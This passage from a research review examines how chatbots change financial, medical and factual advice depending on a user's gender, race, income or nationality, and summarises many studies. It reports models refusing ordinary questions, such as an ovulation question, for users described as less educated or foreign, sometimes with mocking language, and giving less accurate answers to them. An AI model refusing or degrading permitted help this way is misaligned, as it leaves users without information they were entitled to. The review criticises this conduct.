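But some of the differences may be in how people word their questions. Mentioning groceries doesn't show how much risk a person should take with savings for a retirement thirty years away. Two people with the same debts and goals could get different advice because one describes a household budget and the other a portfolio, in which case the model would be amplifying a difference in how they ask.

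Results for other groups in the study suggest that differences in advice don't always reflect what people need. People who hadn't recently used AI for financial advice wrote questions that led to about $100,000 less wealth at 60, mostly because GPT-5.2 advised them to save less, but inexperience with chatbots is no reason to save less for retirement. Questions from people with lower financial literacy led to $46,000 less, mainly because GPT-5.2 advised them to hold a smaller share in stocks. These groups may also differ in their real circumstances, so the comparison isn't conclusive.

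AI "does more than just echo user prompts", as Choukhmane says in MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* (2026), so a developer can't fully defend the author effect by saying that the model only answers what people ask. Only 6 percent of respondents mentioned keeping money easily accessible, but GPT-5.2 brought it up in 84 percent of its answers. High-yield savings accounts appeared in 3.5 percent of questions and 59 percent of answers. A model that brings up emergency savings this often could also ask a woman with a question about groceries whether she has money she won't need for decades.

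Researchers could separate content from style by rewriting every question in the same neutral language while keeping its goals, debts and other facts. The part of the author effect that disappeared would be due to wording, and the rest would be due to content and would probably be legitimate tailoring. Asking everyone for the same details through a structured prompt would serve a similar purpose in ordinary use.

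Even the part of the difference in advice that comes from the content of users' questions may have an unfair origin. Bohren, Hull and Imas (2025), in *Systemic Discrimination*, study how discrimination in one decision can contribute indirectly to disparities in another. For example, a woman whose employer underpaid her may have more debt, and advice to pay it off first would pass on the effect of the earlier discrimination. It would still be good advice, because telling her to buy stocks instead would leave her with the debt and do nothing about her pay.

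### Two readings of the label effect

Choukhmane and colleagues don't say whether GPT-5.2 is inferring users' risk preferences or job security, or reproducing stereotypes from its training data. They add that gender is a coarse signal even where it does correlate with such traits, and that a model that makes this inference should ideally tell the user.

In comments to Vereckey, Choukhmane defends some differences in advice on the ground that men and women differ in life expectancy and income risk. Life expectancy would usually raise women's equity share, so income risk is the more plausible explanation for the lower share here. A model might assume that a woman is more likely to stop work or lose her job and therefore needs safer savings. But the label effect is an average over questions that include whatever their writers said about their work, and a user with a secure job could not know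 that the model had assumed otherwise.

The data may already allow a partial test of whether GPT-5.2 was guessing at risk tolerance. About 40 percent of the investment questions contained words related to risk preference. That figure probably overstates how many people described their own tolerance, because "safer" counted as such a word and the survey's instructions used it. Still, Choukhmane and colleagues could estimate the label effect for only the people who clearly said how much risk they wanted. If GPT-5.2 was guessing, the effect should be much smaller for them than for everyone else.

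The race label effects are small, but the race results still call for caution. The estimates rule out label effects as large as the gender effect, but only narrowly in the Asian comparison, where the 95 percent confidence interval extends to −0.51 points. The author effects are even less certain because only about 100 respondents were Black and 60 were Asian. The survey collected no data on Hispanic ethnicity.

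Another caveat is that safeguards may catch a plain statement of race but miss a name or a dialect. Gemini 3.1 Pro's apparent response to names in the conjoint experiment tentatively supports this. A better test would leave out the sentence about race and sign the same real questions with different names, using many for each group.

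## Medical cases with the clinical facts held fixed

Medical advice is easier to check than financial advice. How much someone should invest in stocks depends on what that person wants, so a study can show that a demographic label changed the answer without showing which answer was better. But nearly everyone who asks about chest pain wants the same thing, and guidelines, laboratory tests and doctors' judgements give some idea of what the symptoms require. What they require sometimes depends on the patient's sex, age or ancestry.

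### Sex, race and a kidney test

Creatinine is a waste product of muscle that the kidneys remove from the blood. Doctors convert its level into an estimate of how fast the kidneys filter blood, called eGFR. For creatinine levels above k, the formula that American kidney specialists have recommended since 2021 is

eGFR = 142 × (creatinine ÷ k)^−1.2 × 0.9938^age × f

where k is 0.9 and f is 1 for men, and k is 0.7 and f is 1.012 for women.

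Suppose a man and a woman, both 50, each ask a chatbot about a creatinine level of 1.2 milligrams per decilitre. The man's estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), a measure of kidney function, is 74 and the woman's is 55. An eGFR that stays below 60 for three months indicates chronic kidney disease, so the chatbot should tell the woman to have the test repeated and to ask a doctor before taking ibuprofen regularly. If it gave her the same reassurance it gave the man, it could miss kidney disease.

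The formula that estimates kidney function from blood creatinine includes sex because muscle produces creatinine and men have more muscle on average. The formula can therefore be inaccurate for a very muscular woman. A blood test for cystatin C, a protein whose level depends much less on muscle, can correct the estimate.

Until 2021 the standard formula also used race, multiplying the result by 1.159 for Black patients. Black participants in the original research had higher creatinine on average at the same measured kidney function, but nobody had established why, and race is a crude stand-in for whatever the cause was. American patients can usually start accumulating waiting time for a kidney transplant once their eGFR falls to 20, but a Black patient whose unadjusted result was 18 got an adjusted result of 20.9 and could not start yet.

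Because it omits race, the new formula slightly underestimates kidney function in Black patients on average and slightly overestimates it in others. Specialists accepted these errors partly because they judged the old adjustment unfair, so the guideline used as an outside standard includes a value judgement.

Some guidelines still use ancestry. The anti-seizure drug carbamazepine can cause a life-threatening skin reaction in people with a gene variant that is more common in parts of Asia. The American drug label therefore recommends testing patients with ancestry from those regions for the variant before they take the drug. Once the test result is known, ancestry adds little information about this risk.

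A model trained on older medical writing may still repeat race-based adjustments that have since been discarded. *Same child, different risk*, a study of advice about childhood obesity, cites earlier work in which four commercial models repeated debunked claims about race and medicine.

### A headache that is urgent in either sex

In *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage*, Wong (2026) tested a case in which sex may change the likely diagnosis but shouldn't change how quickly the patient needs care. The message, written in the patient's voice, described two weeks of constant headache that painkillers didn't help, blurred vision, nausea on most mornings and seeing spots. These symptoms suggest raised pressure around the brain. Wong varied only the patient's age and sex, sent each version 30 times to three models, and made them choose between the emergency room, a doctor's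 appointment and self-care.

| Patient | Sent to the emergency room by Gemini 3.5 Flash | By Claude Sonnet 4.6 | By GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man, 25 | 23% | 97% | 67% |
| Woman, 25 | 0% | 7% | 7% |
| Man, 38 | 33% | 100% | 93% |
| Woman, 38 | 0% | 100% | 73% |
| Age 38, sex not stated | 17% | 100% | 100% |
| Man or woman, 65 | 90% | 100% | 100% |

Wong's explanation is that the models choose a diagnosis first and base the urgency on it. For young women they favoured idiopathic intracranial hypertension, a rise in pressure in the skull with no identifiable cause, which affects five to nine times as many women as men. That is a reasonable guess, but the condition can permanently destroy a patient's sight, and a chatbot can't distinguish it from a tumour or a blood clot from a message alone. Clots in the veins of the brain are also more common in young women, especially during pregnancy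 or while taking the contraceptive pill, which is a reason not to lower the urgency for them.

The explanation fits the data only partly. Claude named the condition for every 25-year-old man and woman, yet it sent nearly all the men to the emergency room and hardly any of the women. Its answers to the men usually listed a tumour or other mass as an alternative. But Gemini mentioned a mass in 87 percent of its answers to women aged 25 and 38, and sent none of them to the emergency room. Asking the models to rate urgency without giving a diagnosis would test the explanation more directly.

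The gaps may also look larger than they would in an ordinary conversation. Many of the answers that recommended a doctor's appointment for women called for prompt or urgent assessment, so the three categories understate how much the answers agreed. Wong used a low temperature, which makes a model give its most likely answer more consistently, so a modest change in the probabilities can turn a rate of 7 percent into 97 percent. No doctors assessed the case for comparison. Still, a 25-year-old woman with these symptoms needs an urgent examination, and an ordinary appointment could come too late to save her sight.

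### Emergency cases with 32 descriptions

Most medical experiments describe the patient in the third person, as a doctor would to a clinical tool. The largest is *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models*, which Omar, Soffer and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. They used 1,000 emergency cases, half real and half synthetic, and wrote 32 versions of each. One version gave no social information, and the others labelled the patient with traits such as race, income, housing, sexual orientation or gender identity. Nine models produced more than 1.7 million answers, according to *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, an account from Mount Sinai, the hospital where several of the researchers work. That is about six answers for each combination of model, case and version.

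The models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental-health assessments for patients labelled Black, unhoused or LGBTQIA+. For some LGBTQIA+ groups, they recommended mental-health assessments about six to seven times as often as the researchers considered clinically indicated. They recommended CT and MRI scans more often for high-income patients, and basic tests or no tests more often for low- and middle-income patients. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (Tzortzatou Nanopoulou, 2026) also discusses this income difference.

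Omar, Soffer and colleagues compared each model's answers with its own answer to the version with no social information and with a baseline derived from physicians. They concluded that neither clinical reasoning nor guidelines supported differences this large.

The comparison with the unlabelled version is good evidence that the labels changed the answers, but it doesn't show which answers were right. If a model recommends a scan for a rich patient but not for a poor one, either the poor patient is missing a useful test or the rich patient is getting a useless one, which costs money and, if it is a CT scan, involves radiation.

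The physicians' baseline helps with that question, but it is less firm than a laboratory measurement. Doctors disagree about many emergency cases, and even when they agree on what an unlabelled case needs, a label might justify a different plan. An emergency doctor might reasonably keep an unhoused patient in hospital when another patient with the same infection could go home to rest.

That defence is much weaker for the mental-health results. If depression were twice as common in a group, a model that referred patients in proportion to the risk would make about twice as many referrals, not six or seven times as many. The ratio also doesn't show how many patients are involved. Six to seven times the number who needed an assessment would be 18 to 21 percent of patients if 3 percent needed one, but 60 to 70 percent if 10 percent did.

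An unnecessary mental-health referral can do harm even though it looks like extra care. It may offend a patient who came about a broken wrist, and it may lead doctors to treat a physical illness as a psychological one. A couple of questions about mood would be a much better guide to whether a referral is needed than the patient's sexual orientation.

### Other conditions and other models

A later experiment on digestive complaints found the same tendency but much smaller effects. Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues (2025), in *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology*, generated 100 clinic cases with OpenAI's o1 model, and two senior gastroenterologists reviewed them. Ten models then answered four questions about 34 versions of each case: whether the bowel disorder was functional (not explained by visible damage), and whether the patient needed more tests, an endoscopy,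 or a mental-health referral.

The differences were largest and most frequent for mental-health referrals. Compared with a patient with no social label, the odds of a referral were 1.50 times as high for a Black transgender woman, 1.63 times for an unhoused Black patient and 1.49 times for a low-income patient. If the models referred 20 percent of unlabelled patients, an odds ratio of 1.5 would mean they referred about 27 percent of labelled ones. Some of these referrals could be useful, because psychological treatment helps some people with functional bowel disorders. But the benefit depends on a patient's symptoms and distress, which were the same in every version.

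In China, *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested versions of Qwen, Ernie and Baichuan on 19 teaching cases. The researchers varied the patient's sex, ethnicity, education, income and insurance, and collected 45,600 lists of possible diagnoses and next steps. An expert panel had already ranked the diagnoses for each case, which gave them an independent standard.

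Changing the patient's sex significantly altered the rank of the experts' top diagnosis in eight of the 19 cases, and changing ethnicity did so in seven, but the changes didn't consistently favour one sex or ethnic group. They may also have been small, because with 1,200 answers on each side of a comparison, even a small difference can be statistically significant. The treatment results were more one-sided, with the models more often referring patients from ethnic minorities to other hospitals. Liu and colleagues interpret this as a possible refusal to treat them. But a referral could also send a patient to better care, so whether it amounts to a refusal depends on why the model made it and where it sent the patient.

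A patient's demographics can affect a chatbot's diagnosis of an eating disorder more when the case is ambiguous. For *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders*, McCalla, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,152 short cases, half of them clear cases of anorexia and half deliberately ambiguous. They gave the cases to ten models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, which newer models have since replaced. The models diagnosed anorexia in practically all the clear cases, whoever the patient was. They diagnosed it in 24 percent of the ambiguous cases, where the answers varied greatly with the patient's race and gender.

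This is roughly what one would expect if the models used identity to fill gaps in the clinical facts. But some results ran against the usual stereotype. Doctors have historically overlooked anorexia in men and ethnic minorities, but in the ambiguous cases the models diagnosed it more often in male patients than in female patients (30 versus 18 percent) and more often in Asian patients than in White patients (46 versus 25 percent).

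The study's models diagnosed depression in 62 percent of ambiguous cases with Black patients and 25 percent of those with White patients. McCalla and colleagues describe Black patients as over six times more likely to receive the diagnosis, but that figure is an odds ratio, and the rates differ by a factor of 2.5. A more detailed analysis shows that Black men had lower odds of a depression diagnosis than White men, so the higher overall rate for Black patients came entirely from women. The models never diagnosed depression in 720 answers about White women, but they diagnosed it in about half of the White men. This is surprising across ten models, so researchers should check the published case texts for differences other than the demographic labels before relying on the racial comparisons.

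The ambiguous cases also have no clear right answer. In one published example, the patient has lost weight and appetite, has become withdrawn and shows little emotion, but denies being preoccupied with food or weight. Depression fits that description better than anorexia. So the largest demographic effects in this study appeared in the cases where the correct diagnosis is least clear, and a lower rate of anorexia diagnoses isn't necessarily worse.

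Averages for a whole group can hide differences within it, as in the eating-disorder study. *Investigating LLMs in Clinical Triage* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2025) also reports biases that depend on combinations of sex and race when models sort emergency patients by urgency.

Some studies have found little or no demographic bias. In *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) reviewed 24 studies published by July 2024, 22 of which reported some bias. They describe one test in which GPT-4's diagnostic accuracy didn't differ significantly by race, and another in which GPT-4 showed no racial bias in diagnosis but recommended urgent care more often to older people. The count of 22 overstates the evidence of bias in medical advice, because the review also included studies of recommendation letters, legal language and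 student advising. The reviewers add that journals publish negative results less often.

### Messages in patients' own words

People who consult a chatbot don't write like a case file. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) therefore altered patient messages without changing the symptoms. They used 61 messages to cancer clinics, with GPT-4's summaries of the patients' records, and 147 health questions from Reddit. They removed cases in which sex was medically relevant, such as ovarian cancer. They then swapped or removed gender words, made the writer sound unsure or dramatic, or added typing errors, exclamation marks or extra spaces.

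Four models, including GPT-4, answered the messages. Another model recorded whether each answer advised the patient to manage at home, visit a clinic, or get a test or other resource. The researchers resubmitted the original messages to measure how much the answers varied by chance, then subtracted that variation. The table shows how much more often the advice about managing at home changed when the wording changed.

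| Change to the message | Extra changes in advice about managing at home |
|---|---|
| Colourful language, such as "wow" and "really" | 12.9 points |
| Uncertain language, such as "maybe" and "sort of" | 9.8 points |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 points |
| Gender words removed | 7.4 points |
| Typing errors | 7.0 points |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 points |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 points |
| All lower case | 6.0 points |
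| All capitals | 5.4 points |

Swapping the patient's gender changed the advice only slightly more often than adding typing errors did. Much of the apparent sensitivity to gender may therefore be a general sensitivity to any change in the text. Researchers who swap demographic labels without also testing a meaningless change could easily mistake one for the other.

MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* describes the result as a 7 to 9 percent increase in advice to manage at home, but those figures count changes in advice in either direction. Changes toward managing at home rose by about 4.6 points on average. Some of these changes were mistakes when judged against doctors' answers, which were available for 80 percent of the cancer cases and 60 percent of the Reddit cases.

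After most of the alterations, the models were more likely to wrongly advise women than men against visiting a clinic, and extra spaces led to about 7 percent more errors for women. A similar gap appeared when the researchers removed the gender words and grouped the messages by the gender that each model guessed. Deleting "I am a woman" from a message may therefore not remove a gender difference in the advice.

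Women could also get worse care because of their writing style. Earlier research cited by the study associates uncertain and colourful language with female writers. If women do write this way more often, they could get different advice from men with identical symptoms, even when the messages don't state gender. This difference wouldn't be legitimate tailoring because the messages describe the same problems, unlike the money questions from real users. However, a small model (Llama 3 8B) rewrote the messages, and its "maybe" and "sort of" may not resemble a real patient's uncertainty. These words may even change the medical content, since a person who "maybe" has chest pain has described a different symptom from someone who definitely has it.

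A follow-up, *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025), compared how 36 medical students and four models judged altered cases, and concluded that changes in gender and style affected the models more. But its measure, mutual information, makes this hard to establish. Mutual information measures how well the answer to the original message predicts the answer to the altered one, and it is low for anyone who almost always gives the same answer. The models hardly ever recommended managing at home, while the students did so far more often. A model that recommended it to 2 percent of patients would score at most 0.14 bits even if its answers never changed, whereas a student who recommended it to 40 percent could score up to 0.97. The models' lower scores may therefore partly reflect their caution.

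The students also often disagreed with one another. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was between 0.2 and 0.4. Medical students aren't experienced doctors, but their disagreement is a reason for caution whenever a study treats a few people's judgements as the correct answer.

Irrelevant details about a patient can change a model's medical advice both in clinical cases and in messages written in a patient's voice, but the effects on particular groups may differ. In the emergency cases, models often recommended more care for marginalised patients than the doctors thought necessary, whereas in Wong's headache messages and the MIT study they tended to recommend less for women. The patient-voice experiments have also tested far fewer groups, and the MIT study used models that are now old. These experiments matter because a doctor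 can reject a poor recommendation, while a patient at home may follow it.

### Income, housing and insurance

Unlike race or sexual orientation, money and housing can limit what a patient is able to do. A person with no refrigerator may need medicine that keeps at room temperature. Someone without insurance may do better with a cheap generic drug than with an expensive one they will stop taking. Both recommendations adapt the treatment to a real constraint, and advice that ignored it would be of little use.

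Whether a patient can pay affects which options are practical, but not what is wrong with them or whether their head injury needs a scan. The adviser should explain that the scan is needed, then help the patient find an affordable way to get it. Leaving the scan out because of cost is rationing, and the patient can't object because they don't know it was considered. Cost is an even weaker reason in an emergency, since American law requires nearly every hospital emergency department to examine and stabilise patients regardless of their ability to pay.

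By this standard, the imaging gap in the emergency cases looks more like rationing than tailoring, because the label gave only the patient's income level, not their insurance status or what they could afford. A low-income American may have public insurance that covers the scan, while a middle-income American may face a large bill. Part of the gap could be unnecessary scans for rich patients, so the case against the models would be stronger if the physicians' baseline showed that poorer patients needed the scans the models didn't recommend for them.

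The mental-health referrals for unhoused, unemployed and low-income patients are harder to classify. Poverty and homelessness raise the risk of mental illness, so asking these patients about their mood is sensible. But a referral doesn't help with rent or medical bills, and a social worker may be more useful to a patient who can't afford treatment.

In the Chinese study, insurance significantly affected where the models ranked the experts' top diagnosis in only two of the 19 cases, but in both they ranked it higher for insured patients. This is a clearer warning sign, because insurance can affect which treatment a patient can get but is a poor reason to change the diagnosis when the symptoms and test results are the same. The models also referred uninsured and low-income patients to other hospitals more often. That might be practical if the other hospital were cheaper, but it could harm a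 patient who needed treatment immediately.

Researchers could separate tailoring from rationing by asking the model two questions about each patient: what care the condition requires, and how this patient could best obtain it. Income should rarely affect the first answer, but it could properly affect the second. Researchers could also replace the label "low-income" with a statement such as "I have no insurance and can pay $200." If the model limits a patient's tests because of the label but offers the full range of affordable options when given the budget, it has been assuming a constraint it could have asked about.

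## Questions whose right answer does not depend on who asks

Much of the evidence so far is hard to judge because users may want different things or face different constraints. Some researchers avoid this problem by asking chatbots questions that have the same right answer for everyone. For example, whether a landlord in Seattle can raise the rent without notice doesn't depend on the tenant's gender. If a chatbot answers "yes" more often to men than to women, it misinforms one group more than the other, and differences in what men and women prefer can't justify that.

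Suppose a model answers "yes" to 30 percent of women and 20 percent of men. If the right answer is "no", women get 10 percentage points more wrong answers, and if it is "yes", men do. For a yes-or-no question, the gap in answers is the same size as the gap in errors, but the researcher must know the right answer to tell which group gets more wrong answers.

The argument works only if identity is irrelevant to the question. Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, point out that extreme tiredness and nausea are heart attack symptoms for many women but may not be an emergency for most men. Salary questions fit the argument less well because several figures may be reasonable, but if the request gives the job, the place and the candidate's experience, gender is no reason to choose a lower one.

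### Real conversations before the question

In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal used PRISM, a dataset of 8,011 conversations between people and chatbots that also records each person's gender, ethnicity, age, religion and country. They followed each conversation with each of about 530 questions, as if the same user were asking it. The questions covered symptoms, legal rights, US government benefits, politically charged facts and starting salaries. A doctor checked that the right answers about symptoms didn't depend on the patient's demographics.

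The study tested Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B, which newer models have since replaced. For yes-or-no questions, it recorded the probability each model assigned to each answer.

The sensitivity score is the share of questions on which a model's answers to one group differ significantly from its answers to a reference group. Chance alone would produce a score of about 5 percent. In some subjects, the score exceeded 50 percent for women compared with men or for Black users compared with White users. It was around 10 to 20 percent for non-binary users, although PRISM includes few of them.

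Each question was tested in thousands of conversations, so these scores can include tiny differences. For symptoms and legal rights, the researchers also chose the versions of each question that left the model most uncertain. When a model is almost evenly split between "yes" and "no", its answer is easy to change, so the scores would probably be lower for ordinary questions.

Some differences also ran consistently in one direction, which counts as bias.

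| Subject | Consistent differences |
|---|---|
| Salary | Lower figures for non-White and older users. Llama 3 recommended more to women than to men, and Qwen3 more to non-binary users |
| Symptoms | Most non-White groups heard "see a doctor" more often than White users, and older users less often than younger ones |
| Legal rights | Llama 3 gave women and non-binary users more favourable answers than men. Qwen3 gave Black users more favourable answers than White users |
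| Benefits | Both models were less likely to tell women and non-binary users that they qualified |
| Political facts | More liberal answers for women, non-binary and Hispanic users, and more conservative ones for Black and older users |

The two models' biases were positively correlated on symptoms (0.68) and political facts (0.81), but negatively correlated on legal rights (−0.52). A group that gets more favourable legal answers from one chatbot may therefore get less favourable ones from another.

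The largest salary gap was just over $400. Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, repeated much of the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and the newer Qwen3.6 27B, and found similarly small gaps. Where groups differed significantly, the gap between the highest and lowest salaries averaged $342 and never exceeded $883. On the yes-or-no questions, the model gave the two groups different answers to at most two questions in 50.

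Individual conversations differed far more, by up to $20,000 in salary and 50 percentage points in the share of "yes" answers. The job and the candidate's qualifications were the same each time, so nothing relevant justified the salary difference.

### Why women were advised to ask for more

Llama 3 recommended higher salaries for women than for men, the opposite of what models usually did in the experiments described earlier. The finding comes from one model and the difference is a few hundred dollars at most, but later work suggests that such reversals are common.

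Differences between models can't be the whole explanation. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 and two small open models on an expanded set of the same questions. It signalled gender through first names, earlier conversations or an explicit note such as "User is a Black male", and race through these cues and African American dialect. In salary advice, all three models favoured men under at least one cue and women under another, and the racial gap reversed in the same way. Across all subjects, a study using only one cue would have disagreed with the majority of cues about the direction of the gap 23 percent of the time for gender and 32 percent for race.

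The direction of the age effect also differs between studies. Weeber and colleagues tested seven models and found that older users got salary recommendations up to $5,000 higher when the request stated their age. Kearney and colleagues found that older users got lower recommendations when a conversation only implied their age. Weeber and colleagues suggest that models may assume an older person has more experience, but that would be a poor reason to recommend a higher salary, since the questions already describe the candidate's experience.

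One reason the cues produce different results is that models can rarely identify a user's group from a conversation. When Tonneau and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to guess users' race, it identified 99 percent of Black users from an explicit note but fewer than 2 percent from earlier conversations. A model may still react to language without recognising the group that uses it. One of the small models, OLMo 2, never guessed from African American dialect that a user was Black, yet the dialect changed its answers more than those of the other models.

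Models also react to what the conversation is about. Neplenbroek and colleagues found that talk of luxury travel raised the recommended salary, while talk of tight budgets or job hunting lowered it. In Gemma's answers, the average difference between two users was:

| Two users compared | Average difference in recommended salary |
|---|---|
| Same topic, same demographic group | $1,483 |
| Same topic, different groups | $1,508 |
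| Different topics, same group | $1,677 |
| Different topics, different groups | $1,681 |

The answers given to users who shared both a group and a topic differed by nearly $1,500. That difference grew by at most $25 when the users' groups differed and by about $170 to $190 when their topics differed, so most of the variation came from something else in the conversations.

Answers can differ between groups because the groups discuss different topics. According to *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), women and non-binary people discussed gender and LGBTQ+ issues more than men did. Neplenbroek and colleagues found that mentioning the LGBTQ+ community led to more liberal answers on political facts. This could explain why women and non-binary users got more liberal answers in the original experiment. Women's higher salaries might have a similar cause, but that would need a separate test. Topics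 are unlikely to explain everything, because including them in the statistical analysis typically reduced the influence of demographic traits by only about 15 percent.

Even if differences in conversation topic explained the whole gap in advice, they wouldn't justify it. In the money questions from real users, a woman's mention of debt could be a good reason to give her different advice. But an earlier conversation about pets doesn't affect whether a headache needs a doctor. Users in Europe and the Americas talked about pets more, and models told them to see a doctor more often than they told other users with the same symptoms.

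PRISM probably exaggerates some of these effects. It asked participants in about 60 percent of the conversations to discuss their values or something controversial, so political topics are more common than in ordinary use. The added question also changes the subject abruptly.

The one-word answers are another limitation, like the bare figures in the salary experiments. Longer replies about a two-day headache might give everyone the same warning signs even if some began with "yes" and others with "no", or they might differ in ways that a single word can't show.

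### Biographies from the United States, Iran and China

Explicit biographies can have much larger effects. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) placed a short first-person biography before 1,000 school science questions and 817 questions designed to expose common misconceptions. The biographies varied the user's country, education and fluency in English. The study drew new attention in February 2026 through news coverage such as Help Net Security's *LLMs change their answers based on who's asking*, but the models it tested (GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B) are long superseded.

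Claude 3 Opus showed the clearest differences by country. The table averages its results for a male and a female version of each biography.

| User described in the biography | Correct on science | Correct on misconceptions |
|---|---|---|
| No biography | 95.6% | 78.2% |
| American, highly educated | 95.1% | 79.7% |
| Chinese, highly educated | 95.5% | 81.6% |
| Iranian, highly educated | 92.1% | 74.1% |
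| American, little education | 92.0% | 74.6% |
| Chinese, little education | 83.8% | 73.2% |
| Iranian, little education | 80.0% | 73.6% |

Scores on the science questions fell much more for users who were both foreign and less educated than for users who were only one of these. GPT-4, however, lost only about 2 to 3 points for less educated users, whatever their country. Llama 3 lost 12 to 15 points for less educated users, with little difference between Americans and others.

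The lower scores for highly educated Iranians are weaker evidence. Poole-Dayan and colleagues adapted the highly educated biographies from those of real doctoral students, so the biographies differed in wording as well as country. In a second test, they wrote pairs of biographies with the same hobbies and nearly the same language, differing only in education. Claude then answered 94.8 percent of science questions correctly for the educated Iranian and 94.1 percent for the educated American, but 69.3 percent for the less educated Iranian and 91.7 percent for the less educated American. Only the lower score for less educated Iranians therefore appeared with both sets of biographies.

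Changing only the name on the highly educated biographies from a man's to a woman's also lowered Claude's average score on the misconception questions by about 2 points.

Some of the lost accuracy came from refusals, which counted as incorrect. Claude refused 10.9 percent of questions from less educated foreign users, 3.0 percent from less educated Americans and 3.6 percent when there was no biography. It refused to tell one user from a Russian village when in the cycle ovulation usually occurs, but answered the same question for others. In another refusal, it described the question as "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village."

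Poole-Dayan and colleagues read the refusals and found condescending, patronising or mocking language in 44 percent of Claude's refusals to less educated users and under 1 percent of its refusals to highly educated ones. Some replies imitated broken English. The researchers suggest that training may have rewarded Claude for withholding an answer when the user might misunderstand it. Claude may instead have imitated broken English because it treated the biography as a character to play.

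The biographies are also caricatures, as the researchers acknowledge, and few people introduce themselves this way before asking a science question. In one, a man named Alexei says he comes "from small village in Russia" and describes his fishing and his old car.

### Results from later models

*Who's Asking?* (Akpinar, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the closest later test, covers occupations and interests more than countries. It placed descriptions of users before factual questions and compared six models. When the description was irrelevant to the question, Claude 3 Sonnet's accuracy on trivia fell from 88 to 60 percent, but the later Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost only about half a point. On biomedical questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy still fell from 53 to 44 percent, and Llama 4 Maverick's from 49 to 45.

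Many of the failures were again refusals. One model declined to say who invented the hovercraft because the question seemed unrelated to the background of the user, who was described as a professional swimmer from Colombia. This suggests the mismatch between the biography and the question may cause part of the loss in accuracy, whatever the user's nationality. The mismatch can't explain the gap between the matched Iranian biographies, which had the same hobbies.

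Two studies are more reassuring. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) tested five open models and found that a user's stated identity changed the length of answers but didn't weaken safety warnings. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) gave 29 models logic questions about people with names from seven nationality groups. For 23 of the models, accuracy with each group's names stayed within 4.7 points of accuracy with the letters X and Y. The worst exception was a small DeepSeek model that refused 46 percent of questions with Indian names and 87 percent of those with Japanese names. When it answered, its accuracy varied by only about 6 points. But the names belonged to people in the questions, so the second study isn't direct evidence about how models treat users.

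None of these studies repeats the comparison by country and education on a current leading model. The gaps have probably shrunk, given the improvement between Claude versions, so the original figures are not a reliable description of today's chatbots.

### When nationality is relevant

Unlike gender, nationality often determines the right answer to a legal or financial question. Even then, the deciding fact may be where someone lives or which visa they hold.

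| Question | What the answer depends on | Can nationality change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Must I report my foreign income to the US tax authorities? | Citizenship and tax residence | Yes |
| Can I work in France without a permit? | Citizenship and immigration status | Yes |
| Can my landlord raise the rent without notice? | Where the home is and what the lease says | No |
| Should I see a doctor about a fever? | Symptoms, health and recent travel | No, but a trip to a malaria area can |
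| Which type of bomb releases most of its energy as heat? | Nothing about the user | No |

A model that ignored an American's citizenship in the tax question could give costly advice, because the United States taxes its citizens even when they live abroad. But a model that refuses to discuss ovulation with a Russian villager only withholds ordinary health information. Security is a weak reason to refuse the bomb question, which comes from a school science test, because the user could get the answer by leaving out their biography.

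Salary advice falls between these cases. A candidate who needs an employer to sponsor a visa may have less bargaining power, but that depends on the visa, which labels such as "refugee" in the Denver experiment don't specify. An investor's home country also matters because of taxes and currency, as the portfolio experiments showed.

The distinction also affects how to read the PRISM results. Many US benefits depend on citizenship or residence, and some of the questions Kearney and colleagues asked don't state either. If an earlier conversation suggested that the user lived in Kenya, a lower chance of "yes" might be reasonable. This matters because Neplenbroek and colleagues found the most differences by birth region, region of residence and ethnicity, and the largest yes-or-no gaps in questions about benefits. The same reasoning can't justify the gender gap in benefits, because the eligibility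 rules in those questions didn't depend on gender.

Race and region are also hard to separate in PRISM, because most of its Black participants come from Africa. The lower salaries for Black users could therefore partly be a response to where they live or what people there discuss. Tonneau and colleagues avoided this problem by using only conversations with people in the United States.

A user's nationality can sometimes justify explaining the same facts differently. Akpinar and colleagues argue that a model may adapt its wording and complexity to the user as long as the factual content stays the same. Someone still learning English might welcome shorter sentences, though a user's own writing is better evidence of their English level than their country is. The multiple-choice tests measured only whether the model picked the right answer, so simpler wording can't explain the lower scores.

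## Evidence from chatbots in use and from their users

In most of the experiments so far, the model had no memory of the user, and the researchers supplied the demographic cue. These experiments are a good guide to products with memory only if a fact stored months earlier affects advice in much the same way as one just typed into the prompt.

### What chatbots remember

ChatGPT's memory feature keeps short notes about the user for later conversations. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI report that the most common note was the user's name, which ChatGPT could access in about 15 percent of chats at the time.

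ChatGPT saves most of its notes about users without being asked. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) examines 7,051 memory updates in real ChatGPT logs and finds that users had requested 4.6 percent of them. According to *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), ChatGPT stores what seems useful for future conversations. But a generally useful fact can be irrelevant to a particular question. If a woman mentions her new baby while planning meals, ChatGPT could still have that fact in memory when she later asks what salary to request.

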